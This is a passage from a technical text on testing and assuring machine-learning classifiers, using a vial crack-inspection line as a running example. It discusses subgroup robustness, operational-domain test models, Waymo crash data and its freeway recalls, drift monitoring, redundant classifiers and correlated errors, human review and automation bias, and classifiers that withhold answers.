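where L₁, L₂ and so on are the average losses in the subgroups. After each batch of training images, the algorithm calculates the loss in every subgroup and gives more weight to those with the highest losses. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted total. This amounts to preparing for the least favourable mix of the listed subgroups.

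The method usually worsens results on common cases. Suppose it lowers the miss rate for hidden cracks from 50% to 10% but raises it for the others from 0.5% to 1.5%. With the old supplier, escapes would rise from 10 to 16 a year. With the new supplier, they would fall from 55 to 24. The retrained model produces fewer escapes whenever hidden cracks make up more than 2.4% of the total.

Shiori Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2019 that the method can fail completely with large neural networks. Such a network can memorise its training images, which reduces the loss to almost zero in every subgroup, so the algorithm has nothing to rebalance. When they kept the network from memorising, accuracy in the worst subgroup rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, and average accuracy stayed high. In 2022, Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that simply balancing the subgroups in the training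 data often works about as well.

Neither method prepares a classifier for a subgroup that is missing from the training data. WILDS, a collection of tests published in 2021, includes a test of tumour detection in tissue images from several hospitals. A network was right on about 93% of new images from the hospitals in its training data, but on only about 70% of images from another hospital. Training to improve accuracy on the worst-performing of the original hospitals gave about 68% on the other hospital. The two-point difference is not meaningful, because results varied by several points between training runs.

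### Testing against a model of the operational domain

An error limit for each subgroup does not specify how often each subgroup occurs in use. Wiesbrock proposes stating these frequencies as a probability distribution over the operational domain and drawing the test cases from that distribution.

In one example, a maker promises that a classifier tells cats from dogs with 90% accuracy in Germany. One tester uses mostly cats and measures 94%, while another uses mostly dogs and measures 86%. The actual mix in Germany would give 90.7%.

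His main example is a self-driving train. The modellers first list what can occur on and beside the track, including types of line, curves, signals, weather and vehicles at crossings. They then divide each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. Each combination of classes is a cell of the operational domain and needs a probability.

There are too many probabilities to fill in by hand, so the modellers state only how common each class is overall and use simple functions to describe how properties depend on each other. For instance, regional lines have more curves than high-speed lines. An algorithm combines this information into a probability for each cell. The testers then draw cells at random and photograph or simulate a scene for each one.

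With such a model, a company can also reuse old tests. Suppose the vial company has a kit of 400 ordinary cracks, of which the classifier misses 2, and 100 hidden cracks, of which it misses 50. The raw miss rate of 10.4% applies only to the kit. Weighting the two results by how often each type occurs in production gives 0.995% for the old supplier and 5.45% for the new one. Wiesbrock notes that the company must also recalculate the statistical confidence. With the new supplier, the weighted miss rate depends mostly on the 100 hidden cracks.

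Random drawing also produces few rare cases. Of 1,000 cracked vials drawn according to the old supplier's mix, about ten would have hidden cracks. To test a subgroup properly, Wiesbrock fixes the property that defines it and draws all other properties from their distribution within the subgroup. The testers would use only vials with hidden cracks, with crack lengths, positions and lighting in the proportions usual for such vials.

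The proposal turns a vague promise of accuracy into a testable one, because buyer and supplier can argue about the model of the domain before the test begins. Wiesbrock reports that even rough models gave better results in his experiments than the common method of testing all combinations about equally often. But a situation that nobody listed gets no probability and no test cases, so a model for driverless cars would have to include freeway lanes closed by road workers. Like Dong and colleagues' operational profile, the proposal is also weak where it must estimate how often rare situations occur.

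### Driverless cars: fewer injuries and repeated freeway incidents

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. According to the company, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were in about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while human drivers would have been in about 58.

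The reduction varies greatly between types of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

About half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end crashes. The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault, so they do not show how many the robotaxis caused.

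Outside researchers have found a similar reduction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers counted only the 64 crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Electrek reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower for Waymo, close to the company's own figure.

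Waymo's results for single cities show how little can be learned from a small subgroup. Its crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, but 4% higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin. At the average human rate, a car would have about two crashes over that distance. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from a tenth of the human rate to three times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports an injury crash rate there 84% below the human rate. Injury crashes are a different measure, but the newer figure suggests that the earlier result was chance.

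The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that neither comparison covers freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%, and its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The company acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately, which is consistent with the mileage argument. It also pools data from many software versions. To show that its cars are safe enough, Waymo relies on a safety case before each release, not on the comparison.

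Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a first recall, after cars drove past ramp closure signs. The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. That week, a Waymo car also tried to pass police who were holding back traffic.

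California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers were present in the closed zones. The department also noted that the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective action. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then took its cars off freeways in all its markets. By 30 November it had recalled all 4,488 cars, and keeping them off freeways was the only remedy so far.

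The 82% reduction describes ordinary streets, so it doesn't contradict the ban. Even a comparison that included freeways would have missed the 11 incidents, in which nobody was hurt, because a measure based on injuries leaves out dangerous failures that haven't injured anyone.

The 11 incidents are not enough to calculate a miss rate either, because that also requires the number of closures the cars encountered. Eleven entries would be 10% of 110 closures but only 0.1% of 11,000. The count also does not show whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and chose the wrong path. The regulator had good reason to act without a rate, because each error could have killed a worker and the first correction had not ended the problem.

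### Drift on the vial line

Drift is a change after release that makes the test result out of date. It can affect how many defective items reach the classifier, how well the classifier detects them, or both.

If the share of cracked vials doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, escapes double from 10 to 20 a year, even though the miss rate is still 1%. To get back to 10 escapes, the company has to halve the miss rate to 0.5%. Based on the two bell curves from the threshold calculations, it would then reject about 19,000 good vials a year instead of 10,000.

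Other changes alter the miss rate itself. A worn camera blurs fine cracks, and a new seal material may crack in a way that was absent from the training images. The table compares a year of normal production with a year after each of three changes. For the dimmer lamp, it assumes that every vial's score falls by half a standard deviation while the threshold stays the same:

| Change | Escapes a year | Vials rejected a year |
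|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10,980 |
| Defect rate doubles | 20 | 11,960 |
| Lamp gets dimmer | 34 | about 3,300 |
| 100 extra cracks that the camera cannot see | about 110 | about 10,980 |

The dimmer lamp more than triples the escapes, but a production manager would see rejects fall by 70% and might think the line had improved. The extra cracks cause the most escapes and leave the number of rejects almost unchanged. A factory that watches the reject rate should therefore investigate a sudden fall as well as a rise, and it needs other checks for defects that the camera cannot see.

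### Finding misses that nobody reports

False rejects are easy to count, because a factory can recheck the vials in the reject bin. Cracked vials that the classifier misses ship with the good ones. At the earlier estimate of one infection per 100 escapes, 110 escapes a year would cause only about one infection, and a hospital might never trace it to a cracked seal. The cracked vials that nurses discard would be a better signal if they reported them, but most nurses have no reason to think that one cracked vial matters to the manufacturer.

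The factory can look for misses itself by auditing accepted vials. Suppose it tests 30,000 randomly chosen accepted vials for leaks each year, at a cost of £45,000. In a normal year, it has a 26% chance of finding at least one cracked vial, so a single find is weak evidence of a problem. If it raises the alarm only when it finds two or more, it has a 4% chance of a false alarm in a normal year and an 85% chance of a correct alarm in a year with the 100 invisible cracks.

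Auditing the accepted vials that score closest to the threshold is a more efficient way to find familiar cracks. If scores follow the bell curves, almost all of the ten usual escapes score within one standard deviation below the threshold, along with about 82,000 good vials. Testing this group would find nearly all of those escapes with a twelfth of the tests needed to check every accepted vial. It would find few of the invisible cracks, because vials with those cracks score like good ones, so the factory also needs some purely random audits.

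Seeded test pieces are a faster check on the equipment. Each day, the staff send 30 marked vials with known cracks through the machine and remove them afterwards. The dimmer lamp raises the expected number of misses among these vials only from 0.3 to 1 a day, which is hard to notice, but it lowers their average score by 0.5 standard deviations. That drop is much easier to detect, because the average of 30 scores would vary by only 1/√30, or 0.18 standard deviations, even if each vial's score varied from day to day as much as scores vary between vials.

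The factory still has to decide how large a drop should stop the line. If it stops when the average falls by twice its usual variation, it has a 77% chance of catching the dimmer lamp on the first day, but it gets about eight false alarms a year. If it waits for a drop of three times the usual variation, it gets one false alarm every two years, but the chance of catching the lamp is 40% on the first day and 78% within three days.

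Test pieces detect only changes that affect them. A set of pieces with wide and hairline cracks will still score normally if a new supplier's seals crack under the cap. The staff should add new crack types to the set as they discover them, and keep the test pieces out of retraining.

### Monitoring the images with SafeML

Another approach, the input-distance monitor, needs no known defects. It compares new images with the training images and gives a warning when they differ too much. SafeML is a family of such monitors. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues used one to supervise a neural network that reads traffic signs for a simulated convoy of vehicles.

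When the network assigns a sign to a class, the monitor compares the image's pixel values with those of training images from the same class. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far values have to move, on average, to turn one set into the other. For two lists of equal length, this is the average of the absolute differences between values in the same position after sorting. If the brightness values are 10, 20 and 30 in one list and 12, 22 and 38 in the other, the distance is (2 + 2 + 8) / 3 = 4.

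The monitor then repeats the calculation with random samples from the training data to see how often ordinary images are at least as far away. If this happens at most 1% of the time in the red, green or blue channel, the monitor flags the image as unreliable. A second program combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. In the main example, a flag raised the estimated probability of a critical recognition failure from 4% to 54%, and the vehicle switched to a simpler form of cruise control. Without the monitor, the program could keep rating the situation as safe after the network misread a speed limit.

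There is little evidence that the monitor works. Arshadizadeh and colleagues list ten cases. The monitor flagged eight of them, including two in which the network had read the sign correctly. The researchers chose mostly images that the network had misread, so the experiment does not measure how often the monitor would interrupt normal driving. They also acknowledge that it sometimes fails to flag a misread sign. A 1% cut-off in each colour channel should flag 1% to 3% of ordinary images, which on the vial line would be 10,000 to 30,000 vials a year.

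Arshadizadeh and colleagues compare only how common each brightness level is, not where the pixels are. Their monitor flagged an image of a very dark sign, a change this method should detect well. It would probably also detect a dim lamp on the vial line. But a hairline crack changes only a few pixels, so the monitor could rate an image of a new kind of crack as completely normal. A distance monitor can therefore warn that the images have left the tested conditions, but the absence of a warning is little evidence that the classifier is catching defects.

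### When to stop and what to test again

The vial company should decide before release which results will stop the line, because stopping is expensive and managers will be tempted to explain away a bad result. It should also decide what to do with the vials already produced. If a daily check with test pieces fails, any vial inspected since the last successful check may be affected, which means reinspecting up to 2,700 vials. With weekly checks, the number could be 19,000.

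The amount of retesting depends on what changed:

| Change | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| More cracks of the same kinds | Recalculate the limit on the miss rate and check the old test result against it |
| New lamp or camera | Run the test pieces, and repeat the acceptance test if their scores have shifted |
| New seal supplier | Test the new cracks as a separate subgroup |
| Retrained model | Repeat the whole acceptance test on unseen vials |

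A new supplier is the hardest change to handle, because the company has no examples of cracks in the new seals until it starts using them. Collecting 53 hidden cracks from the line takes more than six months. The company can't rely on the classifier during that time, and testing every vial for leaks instead would cost about £800,000. It would be much cheaper to ask the supplier for seals that failed its own checks and test the classifier on them before using any new seals.

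## Adding a second inspection: redundant classifiers and human review

A company that can't get its classifier below a strict limit, or can't afford the test, can add a second inspection. On the vial line, the classifier misses 10 of the 1,000 cracked vials each year. Suppose a second camera station checks every vial the first one passes, and also misses 1% of cracks. If the two stations fail independently, the second catches 99% of what the first missed, and escapes fall to 0.1 a year. But if the cracks the first station misses are also hard for the second to detect, and it misses 30% of them, 3 escapes a year remain.

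Let r be the share of the first station's misses that the second also misses, and M the limit for the whole inspection. The first station's own miss rate m then has to satisfy

m ≤ M / r.

The target of one infection in 50 years allows an M of 0.2%. If r is 1%, the first station may miss 20% of cracked vials, but if r is 30%, it may miss only 0.67%.

Measuring r is slow because only the vials that the first station misses count, and the line produces ten of those a year. Showing with 95% confidence that r is at most 1% requires the second station to catch 299 of them in a row. Collecting that many takes about 29,900 cracked vials, as many as a direct test of the combined limit of 0.01% would need. Showing that r is at most 30% requires the second station to catch only nine in a row, which takes about 900 cracked vials.

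### Voting rules

With three or more classifiers, a company also needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Under an "N out of M" rule, a voter accepts a result only if at least N of the M channels support it, and otherwise the system does the safe thing. On the vial line, the result to accept is "good" and the safe thing is to reject the vial. The table assumes three independent classifiers, each with a miss rate and a false reject rate of 1%:

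| Rule for passing a vial | Miss rate | False reject rate | Escapes a year | Good vials rejected a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 1% | 1% | 10 | 9,990 |
| 1 out of 3 calls it good | 3% | 0.0001% | 30 | 1 |
| 2 out of 3 call it good | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.3 | about 300 |
| 3 out of 3 call it good | 0.0001% | 3% | 0.001 | about 29,700 |

The strictest rule almost eliminates escapes but triples the number of good vials rejected. The majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single classifier. Both gains require the classifiers' errors to be independent. For example, if 0.5% of cracked vials have cracks that no camera can see, at least five escape each year under every rule.

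The notation causes confusion because some engineers count alarms rather than passes. Their "1 out of 3" rule rejects a vial if any classifier flags it, which is the same as the 3 out of 3 rule in the table.

### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, apply the strictest kind of rule to obstacle detection on driverless freight trains. They set the tolerable rate of missed obstacles at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than one involving a passenger train. They consider only speeds up to 120 km/h because they found no reliable failure figures for camera-based detection on faster trains.

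Their design has three modules with two channels each. In every module, one channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network, and each has its own camera. A module reports a clear track only if both channels do, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. The system therefore overlooks an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. One module then misses 0.04², or 0.0016. If a train meets an obstacle or badly degraded images twice a day, the rate of missed obstacles is

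2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

which is about 300 times below the limit. One module alone would miss 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, according to Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a longer report on the same project. Two modules would reach about 2 × 10⁻⁷, slightly above the limit.

The drawback is needless braking, because a false alarm in any channel stops the train. At ten images a second each, six channels process 216,000 images an hour. If each channel raised a false alarm on one image in a million, independently, the train would stop unnecessarily about every five hours. Peleska and colleagues therefore suggest moving to a majority rule once the channels improve. By the same arithmetic, each channel could then miss at most 2.5% of obstacles.

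### Testing the train's neural network

Redundancy makes the limit on one channel easy to test. If a channel detects 74 different obstacles without a miss, its miss rate is at most 4%, with 95% confidence. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a more thorough test, meant to reveal whether training failed to cover a whole type of obstacle.

Testers first analyse how the network transforms images from layer to layer, and use the result to sort obstacle images into classes that the network treats alike. They then draw random obstacle images until every known class has come up at least once. This is an example of the coupon collector's problem. With 100 equally common classes, it takes 519 images on average.

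The testers next suppose that the network always misses one hidden class, which makes up a share p of all obstacles. They calculate how many images they must draw to be almost sure of finding every known class and the hidden one. If they draw that many and no hidden class appears, they conclude that any such class makes up less than p of all obstacles.

Unlike an ordinary count of misses, this procedure checks that the test has covered everything the network distinguishes. But it doesn't reduce the number of images needed to find rare failures. Ruling out a class that makes up 1 in 1,000 obstacles still takes about 3,000 images under the zero-failure rule. Peleska and colleagues tried the network analysis only on handwritten digits, because no public collection of railway obstacles existed.

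### How far the result rests on independence

To meet the limit, the six channels together must miss no more than about 1 obstacle in 830,000. Suppose none of the six cameras can distinguish 1 obstacle in 1,000 from the track, such as a dark log at dusk. The system then misses 8 × 10⁻⁵ obstacles per hour, about 800 times the limit, even if the channels detect every other obstacle.

Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect when fog or snow has made its images useless, and the train would then stop. For other conditions, they propose recording which pixels each channel relied on for its classification and comparing the two channels' pixels with a chi-squared test, which checks whether two variables are related. If the test finds no relation, they treat the channels' misses as independent.

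This inference is weak. Even if one channel relies on an object's outline and the other on its texture, poor light can remove both. A test may also find no relation because it has too few images to detect one. Counting joint misses would be more direct, but showing a rate of 1 in 830,000 takes about 2.5 million obstacles. A single train that encounters two a day would need 3,400 years, the same time as for any other test of a 10⁻⁷ limit.

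The railway standard EN 50129 allows redundancy as an argument only against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore rely on ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, which lets assessors take machine learning errors into account. They calculate what six independent channels would achieve, but they have not demonstrated that real channels would be independent.

### Measuring shared errors

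If two classifiers have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

A correlation of 0 means that one classifier's errors say nothing about the other's. At equal error rates, a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together. For two stations on the vial line that each miss 1%, the formula gives:

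| Correlation between misses | Escapes a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 |

The correlations in the last three rows are close to ones researchers have measured. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of neural networks to read handwritten letters. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. Using separate training images lowered it to 0.58, while using different architectures made almost no difference. The pattern was the same for small everyday photographs, with correlations of about 0.74 for shared training images and 0.65 for separate ones.

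Separate training data did not reduce the number of shared errors, though. Each network's error rate rose from about 9% to 10%, and by the formula, both networks in a pair would misread about 6.5% of letters, with or without separate training data. Gottschalk and colleagues also penalised networks during training for repeating each other's mistakes. This pushed the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

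Giving the networks different views worked better. Five networks each classified three-dimensional digits from a different angle, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.24. Individual networks were right on 70% to 82% of the digits, but at least one of the five was right on 97%. A factory could therefore add a second camera at another angle before paying for a second network.

Even a small correlation between two subsystems' errors greatly increases the test data they need. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that comparing a car's perception with human drivers by direct testing would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems would need 52 million in total, but a correlation of 0.01 raises that total to at least 15 billion. To prove that the correlation is low enough for the full saving, developers would need about as many images as for the direct test.

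### Different sensors

Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, rely on different physics, so their errors should overlap less than those of two cameras. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same street scenes, which contained 187,544 labelled objects. The third column multiplies the two detectors' miss rates:

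| Distance | Both missed the object | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| All distances | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Within 10 m | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| Beyond 50 m | 58.3% | 47.9% |

Within 10 metres, the correlation between the detectors' misses works out at about 0.16, well below the 0.58 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured for letter-reading networks with separate training images. Still, the lidar detector also missed 28% of the nearby objects that the camera detector missed, close to the 30% in the vial example. Small, distant or hidden objects are hard for both. The detectors complement each other on some objects. For example, 17% of traffic cones were found only by the camera detector, compared with 3% of trucks.

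Sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the object. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that programs that combine sensor data often assume faults are independent. This assumption is reasonable when low sun blinds a camera but doesn't affect the radar. It can fail when a software fault freezes or delays the data before the program combines them, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or shifted sensor.

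### What language models add to the evidence

Most recent measurements of shared errors come from language models. The tasks differ from inspection, but the measurements test the common assumption that models from different makers fail differently. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates affected the share about as much as the correlation did.

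More accurate models can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and CV screening. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies. This measure doesn't carry over directly to inspection, because the only wrong answer for a cracked part is "good", so two classifiers that are both wrong always agree. The important figure for inspection is how often both classifiers pass the same cracked part.

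*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

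Agreement between two classifiers is therefore poor evidence that both are right. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They ask two models about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

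### How well people inspect

A person is the most common second check, and people miss many defects. In 2015, Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories reported a trial in which 82 inspectors examined precision parts for US nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the good ones. She also tried using the inspectors' confidence to decide which parts needed another look, but this was not an effective way to improve the overall result.

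People miss more defects when defects are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in images that resembled X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. They gave up searching sooner when they seldom found anything. Trained experts show the same effect. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans and colleagues slipped mammograms with known results into the daily work of a breast clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in these mammograms, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer.

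Where a factory puts its human inspectors therefore affects how well they perform. About 9% of the vials in the reject bin are cracked, but only 1 in 100,000 of the accepted ones. An inspector who checks accepted vials can't add escapes, but will hardly ever see a crack. One who rechecks rejects sees cracks regularly, but if they missed 16% of them, as Wolfe's volunteers did at a similar defect rate, escapes would rise to 168 a year, compared with 60 at a 5% miss rate. The factory would have fewer escapes if it discarded every reject or rechecked them with a leak test.

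Frequent practice seems to help. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback kept people more alert to rare targets afterwards. Airports use a related method, inserting pictures of weapons into real baggage scans. A factory could similarly mix the marked vials it uses to check its machine in with the vials people inspect.

### Deference to the machine

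A reviewer who knows the classifier's output is not an independent second check. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct, but for only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Psychologists call this tendency to follow a machine's mistakes automation bias.

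On the vial line, automation bias raises r. A reviewer might catch 80% of the classifier's misses when working alone but only half after seeing the verdict "good", which would leave 5 escapes a year instead of 2. The company can reduce this bias by having the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the classifier's, but cracks that are faint to the camera will often be faint to the reviewer too.

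People and machines can do better together than either does alone. In 2022, Christian Leibig and colleagues tested a breast-screening classifier on past mammograms from Germany. By itself, the classifier was less accurate than the average radiologist. They also simulated a system in which the classifier decided the 63% of cases where its confidence was high, and radiologists decided the rest. Compared with radiologists alone, this system increased the share of cancers detected by 2.6 percentage points and the share of healthy women correctly cleared by 1 point. The simulation reused radiologists' past judgements, so it could not show how they would behave when working with the classifier.

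In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group. In the other group, a classifier scored each mammogram first, and most then went to only one radiologist, who could see the score. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists in the second group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and that false alarms hardly increased. The trial had no group in which the classifier decided alone, so it can't show whether the combination is better than the classifier by itself.

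### Withholding an answer

Leibig's classifier used a reject option, leaving doubtful cases to someone else. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, treats such a classifier as part of a larger system that has to respond whenever the classifier withholds an answer. The ideal classifier would withhold all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones.

Zoppi and colleagues measure how close a design comes to this ideal with two ratios. Let ε be the original error rate, φ the share of all cases in which the classifier withholds its answer, and φₘ the share in which it withholds a wrong one. Then

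reduction in errors = φₘ / ε, and share of withheld answers that were wrong = φₘ / φ.

Suppose a classifier is wrong in 1% of cases and withholds 3% of its answers, including four fifths of the wrong ones. Errors fall by 80%, to 0.2% of cases, and 27% of the withheld answers are wrong. The 80% and 27% figures combine misses and false rejects. On the vial line, sending a middle band of scores to a leak test removed 99.9% of all errors but only 76% of the misses, so a company with a limit on misses has to calculate the reduction for misses separately.

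The classifier also has to flag its own doubtful cases. Some designs compare each input with the training data, and others check whether several networks agree or whether a network's internal activity looks unusual. All these methods can fail, because networks often assign high confidence to inputs far from anything in their training data, and several networks can agree on the same wrong answer.

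### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

A withheld answer is harmless only if the system has a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without endangering anyone. The vial line has one, since a doubtful vial can sit in a tray until someone tests it. Railways also suit this approach because their control systems rely on regular messages from each component. If a component stays silent for several cycles, the control system treats it as faulty and stops the train. A classifier that withholds several answers in a row would also stop the train.

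Uncertain classifications are harder to handle in cars. When a classifier is uncertain about a distant traffic sign, the car can wait for a closer view, as Zoppi and colleagues point out, provided it still has time to brake. If the uncertainty concerns a pedestrian just ahead, the car may have to brake at once. The hazard analysis for the simulated braking system SMIRK found that needless emergency braking can itself cause a crash, so withheld answers need a limit too.

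An aircraft in flight can't stop when a classifier gives no answer. If it depends on that answer and has no fallback, a missing answer is a failure just like a wrong one, and both count towards the error budget. The classifier in the example was wrong in 1% of cases when it always answered. Now that it can decline to answer, it gives a wrong answer in 0.2% of cases and none in 3%, so its dangerous failure rate is 0.2% in a system with a safe state and 3.2% in a system without one.

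Aircraft designers can still use such a classifier if the crew or another instrument can take over whenever it gives no output. The fallback then needs its own share of the error budget. Designers should measure the fallback's miss rate in the conditions in which the classifier gives no output, because fog that hides a runway from a camera also hides it from the pilot.
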